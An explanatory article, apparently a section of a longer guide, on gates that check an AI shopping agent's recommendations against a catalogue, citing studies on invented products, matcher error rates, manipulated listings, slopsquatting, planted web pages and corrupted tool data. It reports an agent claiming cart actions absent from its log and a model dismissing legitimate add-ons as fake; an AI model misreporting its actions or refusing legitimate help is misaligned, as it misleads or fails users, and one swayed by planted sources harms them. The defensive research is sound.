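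Bouchekir and colleagues entered the assistant in a competition with 30 hidden tasks and three attempts at each. It completed 80.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 66.7% for the organisers' baseline, and 53.3% on all three attempts, compared with 50.0%. It took 19.2 seconds per turn, while the baseline took 3.2. The system combines 25 such checks with repeated revisions and a model that reviews doubtful cases, so these results don't show how much the identifier rule contributes. Looking up a code in a list should account for very little of the delay.

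### How extraction errors become gate errors

Any item that extraction misses reaches the user unchecked. If extraction finds 75% of bad items and the checker stops 95% of those, the gate stops only about 71% of bad items (0.75 × 0.95). Even a perfect checker would raise that only to 75%.

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) shows how easily an extractor can miss products. The extractor looked for catalogue names in a model's laptop advice and found a product in only 75.0% of the answers. It could miss even a plain "Dell XPS 13". As a result, the model seemed to agree with online recommendations 16.9 percentage points more often when it picked from a numbered list than when it wrote freely. The difference was only 1.4 points on requests where the extractor had found a product in every free-text answer.

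The extractor has to recognise when a phrase is being used as a product name, whether or not the product exists. This is another reason not to find items by searching for catalogue names, since that would miss items like Pair C, which aren't in the catalogue and which the gate most needs to catch.

A gate can split a draft's statements too little or too much. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that models often accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supports only some of them. If the gate checked "D is a waterproof leather boot" as a single claim, it might pass it on a record that confirmed only the leather. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that splitting too far can remove necessary context. "Pair A is £10 under your budget" could become "pair A is £10", which the record contradicts, and the gate would reject a good boot.

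Finer splitting also gives the checker more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, and the gate holds back an item if any claim about it fails. If the errors are independent, a boot with five true claims has a 9.6% chance of being rejected, and one with ten has an 18.3% chance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, finds mixed evidence on whether splitting helps. A shop can sensibly stop splitting once each claim can be checked against one field of a record or, for a comparison, the same field of two records.

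A shop can reduce missed items by combining the methods. The agent submits a list of boots with copied IDs, and a separate extractor reads the prose for product names. Any name that isn't on the agent's list counts as a new item and goes to the existence check. This would catch the Fellmark Summit mentioned in a passing comparison, unless the extractor missed it too.

### Testing extraction on its own

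A test of the whole gate can't show whether an error came from extraction or from the checker. To measure extraction errors separately, a person can mark every item and claim in a sample of drafts without seeing the extractor's output, then compare the two and count the missed items, missed claims, and claims whose meaning the extractor changed. Missed items are worth reporting separately because the gate runs no checks on them.

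*VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, offers a good model for such a test. Its creators checked how the system had split 120 passages into claims and found problems in 11. Five splits slightly changed the meaning, three were incomplete, two left a word such as "it" unexplained, and one produced an uninformative claim. None left a claim out. When the creators corrected the faulty splits by hand and reran the rest of the system, the scores across all 120 passages changed by an average of only 0.006.

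A shop could do the same with its gate and count how many verdicts change when the checker receives the corrected list. It would need a fairly large sample, since finding no omissions in 120 passages is still consistent with a true omission rate of about 2.5%. Real drafts may also contain few invented items, so the testers should add some, for example by putting made-up names in comparisons, hedged suggestions and long lists, where an extractor is most likely to overlook them.

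## Checking that a named item is in the catalogue

Once the gate has a list of new items, it looks for each one in the catalogue. This check should stop pair C, the invented boot, and let through pair B, which the shop sells under a longer title. It should also return the correct record for each boot it finds, because the later checks on price and material use that record.

### Looking up an identifier

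If the agent has to copy each boot's product ID from a search result, the ID is enough to tell pair B from pair C. A program still has to look up every ID in the catalogue, since models can make them up. In *AgenticShop*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) had eight AI systems find products on the open web. ChatGPT Search invented about 20% of its product references, sometimes giving an Amazon product number that doesn't exist. Other links led to real pages that weren't about a product, such as lists of search results. These systems date from 2025 and newer ones may invent fewer links, but a lookup takes so little computation that a shop gains little by skipping it.

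The program can also catch a real ID on the wrong boot by comparing the name in the draft with the title in that ID's record. If the agent attached B's ID to C's name, the name and the title would have little in common.

When a name arrives without an ID, as in a passing comparison, the gate has only the name to go on.

### Comparing titles

Suppose the draft calls pair B the "Haldon Trek", and the catalogue lists it as "Haldon Trek HT20 Brown". The draft calls pair C the "Fellmark Crag Winter Boot", which doesn't exist, but the catalogue has an old listing whose title was shortened to "Winter Boot".

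An exact comparison rejects both, which is correct for C but wrong for B. Matchers usually loosen the comparison a little. *HGCRS* (2026), a paper on a conversational recommender, describes a matcher that ignores capitals, accents, spacing and punctuation. If it still finds no exact match, it accepts a name that differs from an entry by one added, removed or changed character, or by a swap of two neighbouring characters. If two entries fit equally well, it accepts neither. This handles typing errors, but B still fails because its catalogue title has two extra words.

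Small edits to product names are also risky. "Haldon Trek 3" differs from "Haldon Trek 2" by one character, and there may be no version 3.

Word-overlap rules are looser. RapidFuzz, a software library for comparing text, includes two that score a pair of names from 0 to 100. The token-sort rule puts the words of each name in alphabetical order, then scores the pair as 200 × M / (L₁ + L₂), where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two names and M is the largest number of characters that appear in both in the same order. Extra words in either name lower the score. For pair B, M is 11 and the lengths are 11 and 22, so the score is 67.

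The token-set rule separates the words the two names share from the words only one has. If all of one name's words appear in the other, the score is 100, however many extra words the other has. A common choice is to accept any score of 90 or more.

| Matcher | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|
| Copied ID | Passes | Fails, no ID |
| Exact title | Fails | Fails |
| Token-sort, 90 or more | Fails (67) | Fails (61) |
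| Token-set, 90 or more | Passes (100) | Passes (100) |

The token-set rule passes C because "Winter Boot" is part of C's name. The gate would then check C's price against the old listing. Both rules also give "Haldon Trek 2" and "Haldon Trek 3" a score of 92, so they would treat these as the same boot.

Checking a second field can prevent some of these mistakes. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) counts a film as a match only if the titles agree and the release years differ by at most two, which separates most remakes from the originals. A shop could require the brands to agree, and the numbers too if both product names contain one.

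### Letting a model choose the entry

None of these rules can detect that "Haldon Trek" is a sensible short name for B or that "Winter Boot" is too vague to count as a name for C, but a language model often can. A search program first retrieves a few entries that resemble the name. The model, acting as a judge, then compares the name with those entries and returns the number of the entry for the same item, or zero if there is no match. It should pass B and reject C, though it can get either wrong.

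The judge can't choose an entry that the search didn't retrieve. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026) tests the search step on product listings that are nearly identical except for details such as a version number or capacity. The basic searches found between 91.1% and 95.8% of the true matches. They also returned many near-identical wrong listings, which the next step had to separate from the true matches.

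The judge must also answer "none" when no catalogue entry matches. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes invented academic references in which a model has replaced a key term in a real title or fluently reworded the title. The nearest real entry then looks almost right, just as "Haldon Trek" would for an invented "Haldon Trail".

Training can help a model recognise when a named item isn't in the catalogue. In *Beyond Single-Negative Preference*, Nguyen, Boros and colleagues (2026) train a model to link names in old newspapers to entries in a knowledge base. When a name has no entry, they train the model to prefer "none" to every candidate the search returned. Their method did better than ordinary fine-tuning, especially for names without an entry.

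### How often models name absent items

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how many items outside the catalogue models recommend when they have no search tool, no catalogue in the prompt and no extra training. Four models each received a user's 30 latest choices and recommended ten more items, with a confidence rating for each. The study used about 300 users for each of three catalogues, and a model judged which recommendations were in the catalogue.

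| Catalogue | Entries | Mistral Large | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 62,423 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 150,346 | 11.6% | 12.9% | 38.7% | 14.4% |
| Amazon (toys and games) | 890,874 | 49.3% | 53.6% | 61.0% | 50.6% |

The percentages are the shares of recommendations that the judge could not find in the catalogue. Some of these items may be real, because a toy that exists but isn't in Amazon's data counts as absent, just like one that the model made up. Both are equally useless to a shop, since it can't sell either.

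The differences between catalogues are much larger than most differences between models. Ravikumar suggests that the models repeat what they memorised in training. Film titles appear all over the web, while the full name of an obscure toy may appear on a single retail page. Earlier research fits this explanation. *TailNLG* (2026) cites a study in which models were less accurate on questions about rarer subjects, and *CoLoTa* (2025) cites evidence that the link between a fact's frequency in training text and a model's accuracy is partly causal.

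The same pattern appears within the Amazon catalogue. Ravikumar grouped users by how popular their next purchase was, and those with unusual tastes received more recommendations for items that weren't in the catalogue. For users who went on to buy a popular toy, 52.1% of Mistral's recommendations were in the catalogue, compared with 28.2% for those who bought an obscure one. For Claude, the figures were 50.0% and 40.0%.

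Fame may not be the whole explanation, because the catalogues also differ in other ways. For example, a toy's title is often a long list of features and sizes, which makes even a correct recommendation harder to recognise.

The rates describe models as they were on 8 and 9 May 2026, used without retrieval. The 0.83% rate of invalid picks in Hu and colleagues' test suggests that an agent that searches the catalogue first should do far better. *SRBench* (2026) also reports low rates without a gate, generally below 0.01%, for locally run models that received users' full histories. One of those models reached 7.44% on beauty products when given only five earlier choices.

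### Testing the matchers on 201 items

Every rate in the table depends on the matcher. The token-set rule, which Ravikumar describes as the most common choice in this kind of research, matches 93.8% of a sample of Amazon recommendations to catalogue entries when it can search all the entries. A human annotator found 48.9% of the sample in the catalogue.

To compare matchers, Ravikumar labelled 201 recommendations by hand, comparing each with eight catalogue entries that might match. The catalogue contained 129 of the recommended items and lacked the other 72. Each matcher then classified the same items using the same entries.

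The study reports precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items a matcher accepts that really are in the catalogue. Recall is the share of real items that it accepts, so a gate's false rejection rate is 1 minus recall. The false acceptance rate takes one more step. The token-set rule had a recall of 0.953 and a precision of 0.778:

- It accepted 0.953 × 129 = 123 real items and rejected the other 6.
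- Those 123 were 77.8% of everything it accepted, so it accepted 123 / 0.778 = 158 items in total.
- The remaining 158 − 123 = 35 were absent, which is 49% of the 72 absent items.

The same arithmetic gives the errors that each matcher would make as a gate:

| Matcher | Real items rejected, of 129 | Absent items passed, of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact title | 65 (50%) | 2 (3%) |
| Token-sort, 90 or more | 49 (38%) | 3 (4%) |
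| Token-set, 90 or more | 6 (5%) | 35 (49%) |
| Model judge | 16 (12%) | 8 (11%) |
| Accept everything | 0 | 72 (100%) |

Exact matching would let very few bad items through, but it would also hide half of the good ones. The token-set rule errs the other way and stops only about half of the bad items. The model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, makes both kinds of error at a moderate rate.

Researchers often rank matchers by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). F1 is a poor guide for a gate because it can give a high score to a method that stops nothing. On these items, accepting everything has an F1 of 0.782, higher than exact matching (0.656) and token-sort (0.755).

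A shop can combine the methods by accepting exact matches and sending only the remaining names to the judge. Exact matching would have accepted 66 of these 201 items without a model. The combination would have rejected at most 16 real items and passed at most 10 absent ones, 8 from the judge and 2 from exact matching. The judge is cheap anyway, since Ravikumar paid about $12 for 18,833 verdicts, or 64 cents per thousand.

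In that run, the judge also sometimes left an item out of its answer when handling batches of ten. In a later check, this happened to 1.0% of items. The program recorded the omitted items as absent from the catalogue. In a gate, each omission could cause a false rejection, so the program should ask the judge again when a verdict is missing.

There are several reasons to treat the judge's error rates as rough:

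- One person labelled all the items, on a form that displayed the judge's verdict. A second round on 59 items with the verdict hidden gave the same label 94.9% of the time, but some of the candidate entries had changed as well.
- The sample is small. With 72 absent items, the judge's true false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%.
- Ravikumar chose the sample partly by an earlier verdict on each item, so absent items are more common in it than in the models' ordinary output.
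- If the search failed to retrieve an item's entry, the annotator couldn't see it either and would have labelled the item absent. A real gate has to add these losses. If its search misses 5% of real items, the judge's 12% false rejection rate becomes about 17% (1 − 0.95 × 0.876).
- The scores cover only whether an item is in the catalogue. A judge that linked a real boot to the wrong record would still score as correct, and the gate would then check the wrong price.

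Ravikumar had to discard an earlier set of labels for a related reason. The candidate entries in that round came from the matcher under test, so the annotator never saw the entries the matcher had missed, and its measured recall on one catalogue was a perfect 1.0. A shop that tests its own matcher should have people look for missed entries without using the matcher.

### Other tests of matchers

A model judge isn't always better than a simple rule. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) tested both on 2,194 pairs of product listings from two retailers. The rule accepted a pair if the listings shared at least a fifth of their distinct words. Its F1 was 0.950, and the model's was 0.948. The rule alone was right on 67 pairs and the model alone on 64. The model sometimes gave too little weight to an exact match, such as a shared product code. When the researchers added examples and advice about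 product codes to its prompt, its recall fell from 0.902 to 0.846. A rule this loose can work only if the listings in most wrong pairs share few words, which is unlikely for invented names that resemble real ones.

*Evaluation on Entity Matching in Recommender Systems* (Huang, Surana and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues matched film titles from Reddit to Amazon listings, and a method based on a language model reached an F1 of 94.0%, compared with 78.4% for an ordinary keyword search. But only 48 of the 868 titles had no match on Amazon, and many of the wrong pairs were random, such as the film *Kedi* and a listing for "Jet Li". The results are therefore better evidence of how well a matcher finds an entry that exists than of whether it would stop pair C. The language model also did worse than the best method, a trained graph network, and Huang and colleagues attribute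 the gap partly to details such as exact numbers.

Checkers for academic references have a task closer to a gate's, because they look for invented references. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 71 sound references and 33 faulty ones in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). One, *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), accepts a title if its spelling is at least 90% similar to a database entry. It flagged 20 of the sound references and missed 15 of the faulty ones. The other four each missed between 1 and 9 faulty references but flagged between 28 and 53 sound ones.

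Some of those false alarms occurred because the databases were incomplete or the software misread a reference in a PDF. A shop doesn't have the problem of an incomplete database, since its catalogue is by definition the full list of what it sells.

### Why low net bias isn't enough

Ravikumar chose the judge for its low net bias. Net bias is the share of items a matcher finds in the catalogue minus the share the annotator finds. This equals the number of absent items the matcher accepts minus the number of real items it rejects, divided by the total number of items. Net bias is (8 − 16) / 201, or −4.0 percentage points, for the judge; (35 − 6) / 201, or +14.4 points, for the token-set rule; and −31.3 points for exact matching.

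Net bias is the right measure for estimating how often models name absent items, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total, but each error still affects the person who receives it. Among the 78 Amazon items, the judge rejected 9 of 37 real toys and accepted 8 of 41 absent ones. Its net bias was −1/78, or −1.3 points, yet 17 of its 78 verdicts were wrong. As a gate, it would have hidden about a quarter of the real toys and shown about a fifth of the absent ones.

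The judge's overall error rate was 2.3% on films, 7.5% on local businesses and 21.8% on toys. The errors were concentrated on products that come in numbered versions or several sizes. The gate is therefore least reliable on toys, the catalogue with the most absent items.

The best matcher can differ between catalogues too. On Yelp, the judge rejected 6 of 52 real businesses and accepted none of the 28 absent ones. The token-set rule rejected 1 real business but accepted 5 absent ones. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

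Known error rates can correct an overall estimate. If r is the false rejection rate and a is the false acceptance rate, the true share of absent items is:

(share rejected − r) / (1 − r − a)

The judge rejected 49.3% of Mistral's toys. With r = 9/37 and a = 8/41, the formula puts the true share of absent toys at about 44%. It can't identify which of the rejected toys were real, so it doesn't help a gate. It also needs enough labels. The film sample included only three absent titles, and the formula produced a negative share for three of the four models.

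*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the number of invented academic references from the rise in references that match no database record, compared with the years before language models. This rise can be a good estimate of the total, but it doesn't show whether a particular reference is invented.

### Using the model's own confidence

A simpler method would be to ask the model how sure it is and drop the doubtful items. Ravikumar tested this with the confidence ratings, which ran from 0 to 100. For each model and catalogue, a program set a threshold that would keep a chosen share, from 80% to 95%, of the real items recommended to a separate group of 100 users. It then dropped every recommendation rated below that threshold.

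The filter barely reduced the share of items absent from the catalogue. Across 48 combinations of model, catalogue and threshold, the median fall was 0.02 percentage points and the largest was 1.65. In 18 cases the share rose. Even with the strictest threshold, absent items made up 50.6% of the toys Claude named, the same as without a filter.

The ratings failed because they were almost the same for items that were in the catalogue and items that weren't. They also hardly changed between catalogues. Average confidence ranged from 67 to 86 across the twelve pairings of model and catalogue, while the share of items in the catalogue ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. All four models gave ratings that were too low for films and too high for toys.

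Ravikumar thinks the models were rating how good each recommendation was, not how likely it was to be in the catalogue. In a small test on Yelp, a prompt that referred to the catalogue cut Llama's absent items from 12.9% to 1.5% and raised its average confidence from 75 to 86. With Claude, absent items fell from 14.4% to 8.9%, but confidence also fell, from 67 to 53. The new prompt changed which businesses the models recommended, so the test doesn't show that their ratings became more informative. It does suggest that a shop can reduce absent items by mentioning the catalogue in the agent's instructions.

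Evidence on whether a model's stated confidence helps identify correct answers to general knowledge questions is mixed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found stated confidence informative in both models it tested. Asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agreed worked poorly, because the models often repeated the same mistake. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that wrong answers usually came with lower confidence than correct ones, but for one model the averages were nearly identical. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a model that runs on users' own devices. The model's average confidence was 98.8 out of 100, and its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

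Catalogue membership is harder to judge than general knowledge because it depends on what one shop lists today. A model could have high, justified confidence that a boot exists but no information that the shop stopped selling it last week. A gate with access to the catalogue can check whether the boot is still listed.

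## Checking the facts stated about an item and the trustworthiness of its listing

The catalogue lookup stops pair C and gives the gate a record for each of the other three pairs. The gate can compare the agent's claims with those records. It also needs a way to judge the records, because a seller can write a false description and a faulty tool can return a wrong price.

### Prices, stock and sizes

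A program can check most claims that contain a number, but the rule depends on the type of number.

- **Price:** the amount and currency must equal those in the record, to the penny. The program should compare numbers rather than text, or it will reject "£110" when the record has 110.00. It should also use the price for the shopper's size and colour. A claim such as "under £120" needs an inequality instead.
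- **Stock:** "in stock" passes if the count for the shopper's size is at least one, and "only two left" passes if it is exactly two. A total for all sizes would let through a boot that has sold out in the size the shopper wants.
- **Weight and dimensions:** the program converts the record's value to the unit in the draft, rounds it to the same number of decimals, and compares. If pair A's record has 1.2 kg, that is 2.65 lb, so "2.6 lb" and "2.65 lb" should both pass and "2.8 lb" should fail. The rule also has to note whether a weight is for one boot or the pair.
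- **Shoe sizes:** makers convert sizes differently, so the program should use the maker's own size chart instead of a general formula.

Rounding a converted value twice can make a program reject a correct claim. For example, 1.2 kg is 2.6455 lb, which rounds to 2.6 at one decimal place. A program that first rounded to two places would get 2.65, then round that to 2.7.

Stored prices and stock levels also need a time limit. If a value changes at random, on average once every T minutes, the chance that it has changed after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T). A ten-minute-old copy is therefore out of date about 0.7% of the time for a price that changes once a day, and 8% of the time for stock that changes every two hours. A shop can use this formula to calculate each field's time limit from the error rate it will tolerate.

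### Descriptive claims

An equation can't test claims such as "waterproof" or "good for wide feet", so a model reads the item's record and judges whether it supports them. In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's method, the judge assigns each claim one of four labels: supported, embellished, contradicted or ungrounded. If a boot's record lists a leather upper and a waterproof membrane, "waterproof" is supported, "keeps out any amount of water" is embellished, "suede" is contradicted, and "made in Italy" is ungrounded.

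The study tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as assistants in a simulated shop with 10,000 products. Each model had 160 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer and also judged the descriptive claims, while programs checked the numbers and actions.

| Agent | Actions not in the log | Wrong numbers | Unsupported descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.0% | 3.3% | 23.6% |
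| Gemma 4 26B | 8.1% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.6% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.8% | 2.9% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 5.5% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 8.4% | 1.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5.0% |

All eight agents got descriptions wrong more often than numbers. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 30B made unsupported descriptive claims roughly four times as often as the others, but got numbers wrong about as often as the others did. A gate that checked only prices and stock would miss their main fault. Qwen3 30B also claimed the most actions that it had not taken. In one conversation it told a customer that it had added a cap and a beanie to the cart, but the log contained no such call.

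In another conversation, GPT-OSS recommended liquorice twists as "slightly crunchy", but the catalogue lists them as chewy. The customer chose a different liquorice and ended up with the right cart, so a test that looked only at the final purchase would have missed the error. The same kind of mistake about an allergen would be much more serious.

The simulated prices and stock never changed, so the table leaves out errors from outdated data. Nobody compared the judge's verdicts with human ones. When GPT-5.4 rescored conversations from two of the agents, its scores for factual accuracy were on average 0.052 lower than the original scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is about equal to the better agents' total failure rate for descriptions, so small differences between those agents are unreliable. Extracting and judging the claims cost about 11 US cents per conversation.

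### When the record doesn't mention the claim

Pair D's record has no information about water. A judge that can only pass or fail the waterproof claim has to treat this missing information the same way as a contradiction.

DoorDash, an American delivery company, ran into this problem with a system that fills in missing product details, described in *TRACE* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2026). One agent looks for each detail in the seller's data, in records from commercial data suppliers and in product images, and searches the web if these aren't enough. It then proposes a value or leaves the detail blank. A second agent, the judge, examines the evidence and can search for more.

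The judge originally had two verdicts, pass and fail. When people reviewed the same values, 87.8% of their disagreements with the judge were over correct values that it had failed. Kumar and colleagues therefore split "fail" into three verdicts. The last column below applies the four verdicts to the claim that pair D is waterproof.

| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence that would lead to it |
|---|---|---|
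| Pass | The evidence supports the value | The record lists a waterproof membrane |
| Fail | The evidence contradicts the value or gives no support for it | The record has "not suitable for wet ground" |
| Unverified | The value is plausible, but nothing confirms it | The record doesn't mention water |
| Uncertain | The evidence conflicts or is ambiguous | The title has "waterproof", the description "water-resistant" |

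An unsupported value can count as either "fail" or "unverified". A gate would do better to reserve "fail" for contradicted values, so that the verdict doesn't depend on how plausible the judge finds a claim.

On 500 grocery and alcohol products, TRACE proposed values for 74.7% of the details it looked for, and 98.2% of those values were correct. These figures describe the first agent's proposals, before any gate. Kumar and colleagues don't give the original judge's catch rate, but their other figures allow a rough estimate:

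- The first agent proposed about 1,865 values (74.7% of 2,497), of which about 34 were wrong.
- Of the values that the judge passed, 98.4% were correct. This fits about 1,670 passed values, including 27 wrong ones.
- The judge therefore stopped only about 7 of the 34 wrong values.
- It failed 7.2 correct values for each wrong one it passed (87.8 / 12.2), or about 190 in all.

The estimate assumes that all these figures describe the same set of proposals, and rounding could move the 7 up or down by two or three. Even so, the judge seems to have rejected about a tenth of the correct values while raising accuracy from 98.2% to 98.4%. When drafts are already this accurate, a gate has few errors to catch and can wrongly reject many correct values.

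Under the new scheme, TRACE publishes values marked "pass" or "unverified", blocks those marked "fail", and sends "uncertain" ones to a person. It also blocks any value in which the first agent reported too little confidence. On 955 electronics and home improvement products, 97.4% of the proposed values received "pass" or "unverified". But the results don't show how much the new verdicts helped, because people didn't check these values and Kumar and colleagues don't report how many of the unverified ones were correct.

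Publishing unverified values may be reasonable for background details when nearly all proposals are correct. It would be a poor rule for pair D, since the shopper asked for waterproof boots and might buy D because of that one word. TRACE keeps the verdict separate from the rule for acting on it, so a shop could treat an unverified colour differently from an unverified allergen.

How much a blank field reveals depends on who fills it in. If the shop's own staff fill in a "waterproof" field for every boot, a blank is probably an oversight. If sellers fill it in only when they want to advertise the feature, a blank makes waterproofing less likely. To check, the shop could look up the makers' specifications for a hundred boots with blank fields and count how many are waterproof.

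A maker's specification could also settle the question for D, if it describes the same boot. TRACE discards web pages about similar products or other versions. This matters for boots because makers often sell the same model with and without a waterproof lining. A review of the lined version would seem to confirm the claim about D even if D has no lining.

### Descriptions written to win recommendations

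Suppose pair D comes from an outside seller, who adds "waterproof" to the listing without changing the boot. The claim passes because the gate only compares the agent's words with the seller's.

Sellers have a reason to manipulate their listings, since an agent chooses items partly by reading their titles and descriptions. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) introduces a detector for text altered to make a recommender favour an item. During training, a model compares an honest text with an altered one and uses a set of written rules to pick out the altered one. After every three mistakes, it looks for what it missed and for ordinary marketing language that misled it, then revises the rules. To judge a new listing, it uses the final rules and the three most similar training examples.

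The test used titles of musical instruments on Amazon and names of businesses on Yelp.

| Detector | Amazon: altered caught | Amazon: honest flagged | Yelp: altered caught | Yelp: honest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Model with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| Model with fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Small trained classifier | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
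| Model with instructions only | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Score for improbable wording | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

GuardAgent did best overall. Its results were weakest on titles with a few words swapped for similar ones, especially on Yelp, where business names vary so much that an odd word doesn't stand out.

The false alarm rates look low, but half of the texts in this test were altered. In a real shop, most sellers are honest. If c is the share of altered listings that the detector catches, f the share of honest listings it flags, and m the share of all listings that are altered, then the share of flags that fall on honest sellers is:

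f(1 − m) / (f(1 − m) + cm)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 listings are altered. With the Amazon rates, GuardAgent would catch 88 of the 100 altered listings and flag 297 of the 9,900 unaltered ones, so 77% of its flags would be false alarms. With the Yelp rates, 59% would be false alarms. A shop that removed every flagged listing would mostly remove listings from honest sellers, in some cases only because they used too many exclamation marks.

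The detector also checks only a listing's wording. If D's seller adds the word "waterproof", the text looks like an honest seller's listing for a boot. The gate needs evidence that the seller didn't write to catch this.

### Names that someone registers after models invent them

Software packages show why the age of a listing matters. Programmers install packages by name from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a coding agent recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, someone registers a name that models tend to invent and uploads malicious code under it. The next programmer who follows the agent's advice installs that code, and an existence check doesn't catch the problem because the package is now real.

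In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist at the time. All five models invented the same 104 names, so someone who registered a package under one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

Only about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, and one of those contained malware. At least 23 other names the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries had since removed. A lookup therefore still gives the right answer for most invented names, but it fails for the registered ones, which could do serious harm.

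A check can also wrongly reject real packages. An earlier version of the study counted 127 names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them belonged to real packages. Python programs sometimes load a package under a different name from the one in the registry, much as pair B's short name differs from its catalogue title.

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, supplement the lookup with the package's age, its number of releases, and whether it names an author and has a proper summary. Their detector produces a probability instead of a yes or no. They ran it on 1,734 pieces of code from six models.

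The extra evidence produced ten flags that the lookup alone had missed, all for the same two packages. Both were recent and named no author. Neither was on a public list of malicious packages, and Hillah and colleagues stress that both may be legitimate projects at an early stage. The detector gave each a probability of about 30%, which Hillah and colleagues treat as a reason for a person to check the package, not to block it. The test therefore shows that these signals flag packages that a lookup passes, but it doesn't show that the packages are dangerous, and all ten flags could be false alarms.

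The agent itself gives some protection. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes ten requests for made-up packages. The model used one name as written, which the detector caught, and changed three to similar names that were also suspect. It replaced the other six with real packages. Substitution keeps out the invented name, but the user may get a package that does something different from what they wanted.

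The same thing could happen in a marketplace where sellers create their own listings. If the agent often names the "Fellmark Crag Winter Boot", a seller could list a boot under that name, and pair C would start to pass. To guard against this, the shop can log names that failed the existence check and have someone review any new listing that uses one. It can also look at how long the seller has traded, how many orders they have completed, and how often buyers return items as "not as described". New sellers have little history, so a short record should lead to a closer check rather than a ban.

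### A second source has to be independent

An agent can test a doubtful listing by looking for the same fact elsewhere, but if it searches the web, it may find pages that the seller wrote.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured how often search agents recommend a product or service because of planted pages. They saved real search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then replaced one or three results in each set of ten with fabricated material promoting a particular brand. They tested each question with six kinds of manipulation and once with no planted material, which made 308 cases for each of 13 models. Another model judged whether each answer recommended the brand.

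On average, the agent did so in 13.4% of manipulated cases, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Instructions hidden in a page hardly ever worked. The most effective methods imitated good evidence, such as an official-looking report or several sites that seemed to agree.

Gemini 3 Flash recommended the brand in 39% of cases with one planted source, 55% when two different sources agreed and 77% when three did. Repeating a single source or changing its position in the results made almost no difference. Counting pages that agree is therefore a weak check, because anyone can pass it by publishing the same claim on several sites. A gate should check where each page got its information. For pair D, the maker's specification or a laboratory test would count as a second source, but a review site that copies the seller's description would not.

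A prompt that told the agents to examine and compare sources helped three of the more vulnerable models, though not enough. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6%, and MiniMax M2.7's from 17.4% to 6.1%.

Too much caution can also lead a model to reject legitimate products. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, without planting anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that best resisted manipulation, dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases and gave no useful answers. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten usefully, but when three planted pages recommended an invented add-on, it told the user to install it every time. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often models reject legitimate products.

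### When the shop's own tools return wrong data

Even if every seller is honest, a fault or an intruder can corrupt the data between the catalogue and the agent. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would notice. They took real conversations about investments, in which ten users each made 23 decisions, and ran each conversation twice with seven models. The first run used accurate data. In the second, the tools added misleading headlines and reversed the risk scores, so that the riskiest shares appeared the safest.

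With corrupted data, 65% to 93% of replies, depending on the model, included at least one stock that was too risky for the user. With accurate data, the range was already 46% to 78%, so most of these replies were not due to the corruption. The agents had only ten stocks to choose from, many of them unsuitable for cautious users. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 78% with accurate data to 93% with corrupted data.

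The usual measure of recommendation quality fell only slightly, from 0.744 to 0.723 for the same model, because it doesn't account for the user's risk tolerance. In 1,563 replies based on corrupted data, no agent openly questioned the data's reliability. Wu and colleagues point out that developers train agents to trust their tools over their memory, since an agent that did the opposite would give outdated prices.

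They also ran a small test with 20 retail products and five invented shoppers, in which the tools reversed the price levels. Every reply included an unsuitable product, but they consider the test too small to generalize from.

A simple program compared each risk score, on a scale from 1 to 5, with a trusted copy and raised an alarm if they differed by more than one point. It caught every corrupted reply, because the reversal had moved at least one score by two points or more. When the researchers limited the changes to one point, the program caught nothing, yet 94% of Claude's replies still included an unsuitable share. A shop can compare prices and stock exactly, since they don't need this tolerance. Misleading headlines are harder to check because there is no correct number to compare them with.

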